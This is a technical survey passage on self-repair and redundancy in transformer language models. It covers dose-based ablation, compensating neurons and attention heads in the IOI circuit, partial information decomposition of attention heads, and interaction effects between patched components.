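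To test whether the next layer was responding to a layer's write, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that write between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the write. When they removed the write, the next layer often began to write in the missing write's direction, most strongly in the early layers. The same layer thus opposes its neighbor in normal use and partly replaces it when it is removed, with no abrupt change between the two.

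The cancellation was selective. Patrawala and colleagues used a matrix to approximate a layer's response to small changes in its input, then looked at the directions that made up most of what the previous layer wrote. The layer canceled some of these directions almost one for one and amplified others by about half.

Opposition between neighbors can't be the general explanation of self-repair, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it, even though GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads of any model. The opposition is also strongest in the first two-thirds of a network, while most of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured was in later layers. Part of that mismatch may come from the measurement, since a direct effect on the output is a poor description of what an early layer contributes.

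### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that self-repair has a single mechanism, a fixed response that is already at work before any ablation. If so, the compensating components were already counteracting a signal, and ablation removes that signal rather than switching the components on.

An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, before and after. A backup that switches on when another component fails and a component that adjusts gradually as the signal weakens may look the same in that comparison. The experiment therefore varies the strength of the signal.

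It uses pairs of statements that differ in one fact, such as a correct and an incorrect birthplace, and asks the model whether each is true or false. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carry much of the answer. Swapping their activations between the two statements of a pair removes 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right answers. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

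$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is a full swap.

Every ordinary ablation applies some dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a core neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, its value at dose $\lambda$ is $3+2\lambda$. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5, which goes past a full swap and leaves a stronger signal for the wrong answer than the false statement would. Mean ablation has an average dose near 0, but on single pairs it reached doses as far out as 5.1. With resample ablation from similar prompts, the donor is about as likely to leave the signal in place as to reverse it. This uncontrolled variation in dose could explain some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

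At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the model's lead for the right answer fell. The proposed law is that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma$ is its response to the core. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning that it supports the answer more as the core's signal is withdrawn, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning that it passes the core's signal on.

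### How well the line fits

The experiment covered Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Before any intervention, the researchers used the weights to choose units whose writes promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". Of the 81 units that come after the core, 68 passed the test for following the law: 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. These proportions are weak evidence about the models in general, since the researchers chose the units for the words they affect.

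A unit counted among the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if the line fit poorly. For a few of these units, the line explains less than a tenth of the variation. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

For a better test of the shape, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should do well there. Joining the neighboring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. Beyond a full swap, the responses leveled off and most of the lines no longer fit.

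The fits also use averages over hundreds of statement pairs, and averaging can make a switch-like response look linear. Suppose a unit contributes nothing until the dose falls below some threshold and then contributes 1. If the threshold differs between pairs and is spread evenly from 1 to −1, the average contribution is 0 at a dose of 1, 0.25 at 0.5, 0.5 at 0 and 1 at −1. These averages lie on a straight line, although the unit behaves like a switch on every pair. Plotting the response on single pairs would show whether it is gradual or switch-like.

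Other results support the idea that the response is part of the trained model. The units that responded in the instruction-tuned models also responded in the base models. Units whose reading directions were more closely aligned with the core's writing direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The weights didn't predict whether a slope was positive or negative.

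*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also checked normalization. For one strongly responding unit from each of three models, it calculated how much of the change in the unit's contribution rescaling could explain. The highest figure was 4.5 percent, and in half the cases rescaling would have pushed the contribution the wrong way. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because deletion usually shortens the stream, whereas a swap replaces one write with another and needn't shorten it. The paper says that its result does not carry over to deletion.

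### Counterweights among the name movers

The main experiments used one true-or-false task, so the researchers ran the same test on the IOI circuit. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped their activations between sentences with the two names exchanged. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond, and seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights.

Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and head 11.2 had the next steepest, at −0.13. Head 10.0 was also among the seven, so one name mover partly compensates for the other two. Four of the seven are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups.

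Two other listed backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. They are among the four backups that most resemble name movers, so one might have expected them to respond most. With a different reference value in the measurement, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted the held-back doses less well. It is therefore unclear whether these two heads respond.

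The remaining head, 11.10, at first looked like an exception because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers also fixed head 10.7 at its swapped value, the response of 11.10 became almost linear and nearly four times as steep. Head 10.7 had been absorbing the change before it could reach 11.10, so the slope of one compensating head's response can depend on whether another head can also respond.

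### A dormant backup can obey the same law

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* contrasts its account with the idea that ablation recruits new components, but the equation allows both. In the intact model the dose is 1, so a unit contributes own + γ. If own is close to −γ, the two terms nearly cancel and the unit contributes almost nothing. Once the core's signal is gone, only own remains, so the unit supports the answer, acting as a dormant backup while still following the line exactly.

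The paper's table of fitted units contains an example, though this interpretation of the equation is not in the paper. The values below are averages over true and false statements, taken from the fitted lines.

| Unit | own | γ | Intact (dose 1) | No signal (dose 0) | Full swap (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
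| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, layer 22, part of head 20 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

All four have negative slopes and so count as counterweights. In the intact model, however, the first two work against the right answer, the third has almost no effect, and the fourth supports the right answer. Neuron 4907 is a small backup, adding about 0.1 to a lead of nearly 6 logits. Its intact value could also be an average of small contributions with opposite signs on true and false statements. The law does not rule out a larger backup.

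The slope therefore describes how a unit responds but not what it was doing beforehand, which the word "backup" describes. Predicting the effect of a removal requires both. Removing the Qwen neuron from the intact model should help the right answer, and removing neuron 4907 should change nothing. Both neurons make up for part of the core's lost signal, but CoAx, which looks for effects that grow after a removal, would give neuron 4907 a positive score and the Qwen neuron a negative one.

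The law also doesn't exclude true switches. A unit could show no response to small changes near a dose of 1 and become active only after a large loss. The paper calls this genuine gating and says its results don't rule it out. Its evidence supports a narrower claim than its opening one. On one kind of question, most of the units tested were already responding to the core, and many of them opposed the right answer until the core's signal weakened.

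### Drafts and corrections

The iterative inference hypothesis offers one explanation for why so many of a model's components adjust their output depending on how well others have done. If each layer refines a prediction in the residual stream, a later component makes a larger correction when earlier components have left more to correct, whether or not the model was trained with those components missing.

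Suppose the right answer needs a score of 8 and three components in turn each add half of what is still missing. They add 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. If we remove the first, the other two add 4 and 2, for a total of 6. The first component had a direct effect of 4, but removing it lowers the total by only 1, so self-repair is 3. None of the three is a spare, because all of them are active in the intact model. The second component's write decreases linearly as the first one's increases, since it always equals 4 minus half of what the first one wrote.

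Two findings besides the backup name movers fit this picture. Models can often make a reasonable prediction before their last layer, and some heads respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its input and ran the head again. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium then wrote less in favor of the right token, and the reduction grew with the amount they added. The head may be writing a signal that the task is already done. Adding a large vector also makes normalization shrink everything else the head reads, which could explain part of the reduction, but not why other heads in the same experiment wrote more after receiving their own output.

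Other findings don't fit. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token both seem to get little repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these jobs may be too basic to leave to whichever head does them first. Some circuits also need their parts to run in a fixed order. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention rather than improving a draft of the answer, so a head that could do the same but runs after the name movers would be too late to help.

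Counterweights are harder to explain with this hypothesis. In the three-component example, every component supports the right answer even before anything is ablated, but about 40 of the 52 counterweights oppose it in the intact model, according to the fitted lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A component that only reduces the remaining error would not oppose the right answer unless earlier layers had overshot, which may be what happens. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident, and a component that reduces overconfidence would subtract less when the answer is weaker.

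Patrawala and colleagues propose a different division of labor, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would use the surrounding digits to select which to keep. Opposition between neighboring layers was more frequent later in a text, where there is more context, and it appeared gradually during training. But Patrawala and colleagues did not test the proposal directly. Because it applies to the early and middle layers, it also would not explain why a neuron just before the output writes against an already correct answer.

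## Redundancy as shared information

Two thermometers in the same room are redundant in the sense that, after reading one, we learn almost nothing about the temperature by reading the other. Information theory measures this overlap from recordings alone, so a researcher can look for it in a transformer without ablating anything.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value,

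$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

If $Y$ is a copy of a fair coin $X$, the pair has 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two independent fair coins have 2 bits of entropy together, so their mutual information is zero.

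Now take two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a target $Y$. Knowing that each source provides 1 bit about the target doesn't show whether it is the same bit. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, therefore split the information into four parts, a method known as partial information decomposition:

$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1;Y) &= \text{shared} + \text{unique}_1,\\
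I(X_2;Y) &= \text{shared} + \text{unique}_2,\\
I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \text{shared} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergy}.
\end{aligned}$$

Shared information is available from either of two sources, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Williams and Beer call the shared part redundancy. In transformers, "shared information" is a safer term, because two heads can share information even if neither can replace the other.

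| Example with fair coins | From $X_1$ | From $X_2$ | From both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both copies of $Y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit shared |
| $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$, $X_2$ is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique to $X_1$ |
| $Y$ is the XOR of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit of synergy |

The XOR (exclusive or) of two independent coins is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One coin alone doesn't help predict the XOR, but the two together determine it.

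An older measure, interaction information, subtracts the information that each of two sources provides alone from the information they provide together. The result is synergy minus shared information, as Timme, Alford and colleagues (2012) point out in *Multivariate information measures*. A value of zero can therefore mean that both are absent or that they are present in equal amounts.

### No agreed way to measure the overlap

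The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so it needs an extra rule for one of the parts. Williams and Beer's rule takes the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each value of the target, then averages these amounts over the values.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, found a simple case where the rule fails. The sources are two independent tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the pair of results. Each toss gives 1 bit about the pair, so the rule assigns them 1 bit of shared information, although the first toss reveals nothing about the second. Harder and colleagues proposed that when the target is just the pair of sources, the shared information should equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here.

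According to a theorem in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), no measure for three or more sources can satisfy this condition while also obeying Williams and Beer's axioms and keeping every part nonnegative. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

Different approaches give different values even in tiny systems. Let $Y$ be 1 only if two independent coins are both 1. Timme and colleagues calculate 0.5 bits of synergy with Williams and Beer's rule. For the same example, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, get 0.311 bits with a different definition, which measures how much one could disclose about $Y$ without revealing anything about either coin alone.

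A common choice in practice is the minimum-mutual-information rule:

$$\text{shared} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

This rule never assigns unique information to the less informative source. It also gives 1 bit of shared information for the pair of independent coins. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that it can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources, and describe it as an upper bound when the variables aren't Gaussian.

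### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to the attention heads of several language models. They used 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue, and had the models generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded one number per head, the length of the vector that the head obtains by averaging over earlier positions:

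$$a(h,t) = \Big\lVert \sum_{s\le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s \Big\rVert .$$

Here $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $s$, and $v_s$ is the head's value vector at $s$, before the head multiplies it by its output matrix. The length of $v_s$ is therefore not the length of what the head writes to the residual stream.

For each pair of heads, they then considered how well the two current lengths predict the two lengths at the next token:

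$$I\big(a_{1,t},\,a_{2,t}\,;\;a_{1,t+1},\,a_{2,t+1}\big).$$

A time-lagged version of the decomposition splits this quantity into 16 terms, because information of any of the four kinds at one token can become any of the four kinds at the next. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the terms, one for information shared at both tokens and one for information synergistic at both. The target of the decomposition is the heads' own future activity, not the model's answer.

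Each head's score is the difference between its rank by synergy and its rank by shared information, with each term averaged over all the pairs that include the head. The score is purely relative. Both rankings use the same set of ranks, so the scores always average zero, and some heads would come out as "synergistic" even if every pair had far more shared information than synergy.

Heads in the middle layers tended to score as synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as redundant. This pattern held for heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and for experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative MLP blocks from which the model selects a few for each token. In Pythia-1B the pattern was absent at first and formed gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

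Three interventions tested whether the ranking matters:

- **Switching heads off.** Removing heads from the most synergistic downwards changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order, averaged over five random orders.
- **Adding noise.** Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic quarter and least when they disturbed the most redundant quarter. Random heads fell in between.
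- **Training half the heads.** They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads, with five runs per condition. Training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). With supervised training there was no significant difference.

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If accuracy varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs, a g of 5.0 would be a difference of only 1.5 points.

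### The argument for using these measures

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use words like "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. They propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. They say simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy.

Both papers also connect the parts of the decomposition to robustness. Shared information should survive the loss of a source because another source still has it, while synergy depends on every source. The papers therefore reinterpret the pruning results, suggesting that middle layers may look dispensable because pruning benchmarks rarely require a model to combine separate pieces of information.

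Riedl and Rosas are more cautious in their practical advice, asking researchers to justify their choice of parts, target and time step. For time series, they ask for a comparison with data shuffled in blocks, so that a signal's dependence on its own past isn't mistaken for interaction. They warn that synergy in recordings differs from synergy under intervention, which some newer decompositions measure from the effects of ablations. They rate the core study's ablations as causal evidence and its training experiment as evidence of control. By their criterion, though, the study doesn't establish emergence, because the lengths of the heads' future outputs are not a task-relevant outcome.

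### When every head identifies the prompt

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats the heads of a layer as players in a game and scores groups of them. The data were 500 examples from the GSM8K math set. For each example, Bouchaffra recorded the sequence of tokens to which each head attended most strongly. The score for a pair of heads is

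$$\Delta_{ij} = H_i + H_j - H_{ij},$$

which is the mutual information between their sequences. Mutual information is never negative, so positive scores for every pair don't show anything about the model.

In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads scored about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest value that 500 samples allow. The likely explanation, which is not in the paper, is that almost every math problem produced a different sequence in every head. Any head's sequence would then identify the problem, so any two heads would get the maximum score whatever they did. A head that attends to commas would score as high with a head that attends to numbers as with an exact copy of itself.

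Scores for three heads were always negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as higher-order redundancy. The same explanation predicts these scores. If three heads each identify the problem, their joint score is −6.215, but if one of them varies less, the score is minus that head's entropy. Head 1 in GPT-2's first layer varies less. The lowest pairwise scores in that layer are about 5.4, and the score for heads 0, 1 and 2 was −5.403.

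Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal, although random removal sometimes did better when 12 percent or fewer were removed. A head's pruning score is its entropy plus half the sum of its pairwise scores:

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_{ij}.$$

The score rises as a head shares more information with the others. When two heads have equal entropy, the method therefore removes the one that shares less, which is the opposite of removing duplicates.

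### A common source without a common reader

Bouchaffra's results are an extreme case of a general problem. All heads in a layer read the same stream, and heads in later layers read a stream that still contains much of what earlier ones read. So their outputs will tend to vary together when the input changes, whether or not one head could replace another.

Timme and colleagues give a small example of this. In a network of three nodes, the first node drives both the second node and the target, and the second node has no effect on the target. The decomposition still attributes some shared information to the first two nodes. It is only 0.00005 bits because the links are weak, but it is all the information the second node has about the target.

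Two heads in a transformer can carry exactly the same information even though neither can replace the other. The following example and calculations are original. Suppose a feature $f$ in the stream is 1 in English text and 3 in French text, and each language occurs half of the time. Head A writes $(f, 0)$ and head B writes $(0, f)$. A later component C reads along (1, 0), and another, D, reads along (0, 1). Either head's output reveals the language, so the heads share 1 bit of information about it, like the two copies in the first table. But if we remove A, C receives 0, because B writes nothing in the direction C reads. D loses its signal in the same way if we remove B.

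The time-lagged measure would also count these heads as highly redundant. Suppose the language stays the same from one token to the next with probability 0.9. The lengths of the two heads' outputs are always equal, and together they provide 0.53 bits about the lengths at the next token, all of it shared. Now compare two heads that respond to unrelated features, each of which persists in the same way:

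| Lengths of the two outputs | Total information about the next token | Shared at both tokens | Synergistic at both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Independent of each other | 1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |

The table applies the minimum rule at both tokens, so the shared term is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either head's current length and either head's next length. For independent heads, two of the four are zero, so the shared term is zero. Solving for the remaining terms gives several that cancel and assigns the full 1.06 bits to synergy. But predicting the next lengths doesn't require combining the heads, because each head's next length depends only on its own current length.

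Riedl and Rosas, who also co-wrote the core study, report that it used the minimum rule. But the core study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's rule when it explains the ordinary decomposition. If the minimum rule was used throughout, a high synergy rank could simply mean that a head's activity changes slowly and independently of other heads. Liardi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two time series are each predictable from their own past but hardly related to each other. They use it to explain why one might expect little redundancy when the target is a copy of independent sources.

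Recording only the length of a head's output also fails to distinguish a vector from its opposite, since both have the same length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem by calling the use of length a simplification. In the IOI circuit, a name mover and a negative name mover could both produce longer outputs whenever there is a name to copy. They would then share information, although one raises the name's score and the other lowers it.

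The measure can also miss a real backup. In Gong and colleagues' proof about backups, the backup has the same activation in every intact run. A constant activation has zero entropy, so it shares no information with anything, however well the backup would replace the name movers.

Still, shared activity can help identify redundant components within a single task. On the IOI task, correlation with the name movers' activity identified the known backups almost as well as CoAx did.

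### What the ablations add

The best reply to these objections is that the core study also disturbed heads with noise, in addition to recording them. A ranking that reflected only common inputs would be unlikely to predict which heads do the most damage when disturbed. The ranking did predict this for MATH, at least when a quarter of the heads were disturbed at once.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected damage to redundant heads to have little effect because redundancy provides robustness. This is a prediction about how important the heads are, not whether other heads can replace them. The reasoning works if a copy survives, but they disturbed the whole redundant quarter together, so any backups within that group were disturbed too. The small drop in accuracy could mean that heads outside the group had the same information, or that MATH didn't depend much on these heads.

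Testing whether redundant heads replace one another would require disturbing them both individually and together, then checking whether the joint damage is much larger than the sum of the individual damages. If the heads are just unimportant, the damage should be small either way.

Depth is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones mostly in the early and late layers, so the comparison was partly between layers. A random quarter of all heads doesn't control for depth. Gong and colleagues matched their control heads by depth, and comparing synergistic and redundant heads within each layer would do the same here.

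The noise may also have disturbed some heads more than others. Part of it went into the weights that multiply a head's averaged vector, so the disturbance grows with the length of that vector, which the researchers also used to compute the ranking. They could check this by comparing heads whose averaged vectors have similar lengths.

The training experiment avoids the problem with noise, but it is still confounded with depth. It shows that the synergistic half of one model was a better place to apply reinforcement learning, but not whether the heads in the other half could stand in for one another.

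### Two other meanings of a redundant head

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, define causal and informational redundancy separately. In models that answer questions about images, they tested a head's causal role by replacing its output with random noise with the same mean and covariance, then measuring how much this changed the direction of the layer's output vector. They called a head causally redundant if the change was more than three standard deviations below the layer's average.

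To test for informational redundancy, Qin and colleagues replaced both the image and the text with noise and measured how much each head's output changed. They counted a head as information redundant if its output barely changed. They point out that a head can contain rich information and still have negligible influence, so they removed the causally redundant heads before analyzing the information in the rest.

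Their causal test stops at the output of the head's layer, so it can't detect self-repair in later layers or a small change in a direction that a later component depends on. The cutoff, three standard deviations below the average effect, can also miss heads that do almost nothing. If one of 32 heads has an effect of 1 and the other 31 have effects of 0.01, the cutoff is negative and no head falls below it.

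Neither definition involves overlap between heads. Suppose two heads in a layer are exact copies and both respond strongly to the image. Replacing either head with noise changes the layer's output, and removing the image and text changes each head's output. Neither copy would therefore normally count as redundant under either definition.

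## Redundancy as interaction between interventions

Two heads overlap if removing one does more damage when the other is already gone. Testing this takes four runs of the model: one intact, one without the first head, one without the second, and one without both. This kind of overlap concerns the heads' effect on the output rather than the information they share, and testing for it doesn't require a list of separate channels, as counting paths does. But the result depends on what replaces the removed outputs and on what the rest of the model is doing at the time.

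### Every component has a bypass

When a researcher patches one component, the rest of the stream at that layer keeps its original value. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this remainder the component's bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream that entered the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP layer, it is the stream the layer reads. Later components receive only the sum of the patched output and the bypass.

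In causal inference, a recanting witness is a variable that lies both on the path a researcher wants to measure and on a route around it. When such a variable exists, standard experiments can't recover the effect along that path. In a transformer, the stream entering a layer is always a recanting witness, because the layer's components read it and the skip connection also carries it past them.

Suppose we want to know how the prompt about Mary and John affects the answer through a component M. Let $a$ be that clean prompt and $a'$ a corrupted version with other names. $Y(a)$ is the logit difference on the clean prompt, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the logit difference when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with M's output from the clean one. There are two ways to measure M's effect:

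$$\text{natural} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{pure} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Noising measures the natural effect, by corrupting M in a clean run. Denoising measures the pure effect, by restoring M in a corrupted run.

To compare them, let $h$ and $h'$ be M's clean and corrupted outputs, let $r$ and $r'$ be the clean and corrupted values of the bypass, and let $\Phi$ be the score that the later layers compute. The natural effect is $\Phi(r,h)-\Phi(r,h')$ and the pure effect is $\Phi(r',h)-\Phi(r',h')$. M changes in the same way in both, but the bypass is clean in one and corrupted in the other. The difference between them is the interaction:

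$$\text{INT} = \Phi(r,h)-\Phi(r,h')-\Phi(r',h)+\Phi(r',h').$$

The natural effect equals the pure effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that researchers usually rank components by noising, so their rankings include the interaction.

In a small example, M and its bypass each add 1 to a later unit's input on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| What the later unit needs | Both clean | Only bypass clean | Only M clean | Neither | Natural | Pure | Interaction |
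|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing, it adds them | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The change in score from the corrupted run to the clean one is the sum of M's pure effect, the bypass's pure effect and the interaction. For the OR unit, this is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The share of the effect that passes through M has no single value here, because either M or the bypass alone could have produced all of it.

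### When the interaction disappears

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive how large the interaction can be. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in M's output and in its bypass between the two prompts, and let $\Psi$ be the score as a function of the stream that M writes to. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert .$$

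$\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the score curves. $\bar H$ is the average of this matrix over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The interaction is at most the size of M's change times the size of the bypass's change times the greatest curvature between them.

Suppose the stream has one dimension and $\Psi(x) = x^2$, so the curvature is 2 everywhere. If M changes the stream by 1 and the bypass changes it by 3, the score is 0 with neither change, 1 with M's alone, 9 with the bypass's alone and 16 with both. The natural effect is 16 − 9 = 7 and the pure effect is 1, so the interaction is 6. This equals M's change times the curvature times the bypass's change, or 1 × 2 × 3, so halving M's change also halves the interaction. A function that levels off would give a negative interaction, which is why saturation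 can look like overlap.

The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers add the effects of M and the bypass. Direct effects don't interact when the final normalization is frozen, because the score is then linear in each write. All interaction comes from the normalization and from how later components respond.

To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by average natural effect and again by average pure effect. In the year task, the model must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

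| Task and model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Years, GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | All names are new | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | All names are new | 0.15 |
| Years, GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

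The two rankings nearly agree when the prompts are close, as expected from the bound. For the larger changes, especially in larger models, one ranking is a poor predictor of the other.

Interaction is also nearly absent from many of the artificial transformers that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the stream, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. GPT-2 small has no room for such private channels. In a compiled program, an interaction can appear only when one operation combines M's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. A method can therefore do well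 on these programs without handling redundancy.

### A name mover that hardly seems to matter

The IOI circuit shows how the interaction affects single heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts and changed all the names in the corrupted version. The numbers in parentheses are ranks among the 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Natural effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
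| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 (20) | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Head 9.6 looks harmful in the clean run because corrupting it raises the logit difference.

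A negative interaction could also come from the copy suppressor, head 10.7, rather than from a spare name mover. In the clean run, head 10.7 opposes the write from head 9.9 and suppresses less when that write is missing. In the corrupted prompt, head 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to, so the restored write from 9.9 keeps its full strength. This would make 9.9's natural effect smaller than its pure effect even if no other head could copy names, but the study did not test this explanation.

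The positive interactions also depend on the choice of prompt. An S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from "John", which doesn't help in a corrupted prompt that contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Its pure effect is therefore close to zero, even though the circuit depends on it.

Neither ranking recovers the circuit. Ranking by natural effect moves the four backups that resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. Ranking by pure effect leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads outside the top 26. These values are averages, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads the pure effect varied between prompts by more than its average size.

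Using more similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but it also misses some heads. When the two names are swapped, all four induction heads rank below the top 26 by natural effect, including 5.5, which ranks second when all names are new. This is probably because the repeated name is in the same position after the swap, so a head that writes this position to the residual stream has the same output for both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that only represent that the answer is a country.

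### Removing several components at once

The same reasoning extends to groups. Let $D(\mathcal C)$ be how far the score falls when we remove every component in the set $\mathcal C$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

$$D(\mathcal C)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal C}D(i)+\sum_{\substack{\mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal C\\ |\mathcal T|\ge2}}J(\mathcal T), \qquad J(\mathcal T)=\sum_{\mathcal R\subseteq\mathcal T}(-1)^{|\mathcal T|-|\mathcal R|}D(\mathcal R).$$

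This is the inclusion–exclusion formula. For two components, $J$ is the joint interaction, $D(AB)-D(A)-D(B)$. For three, it is

$$D(ABC)-D(AB)-D(AC)-D(BC)+D(A)+D(B)+D(C).$$

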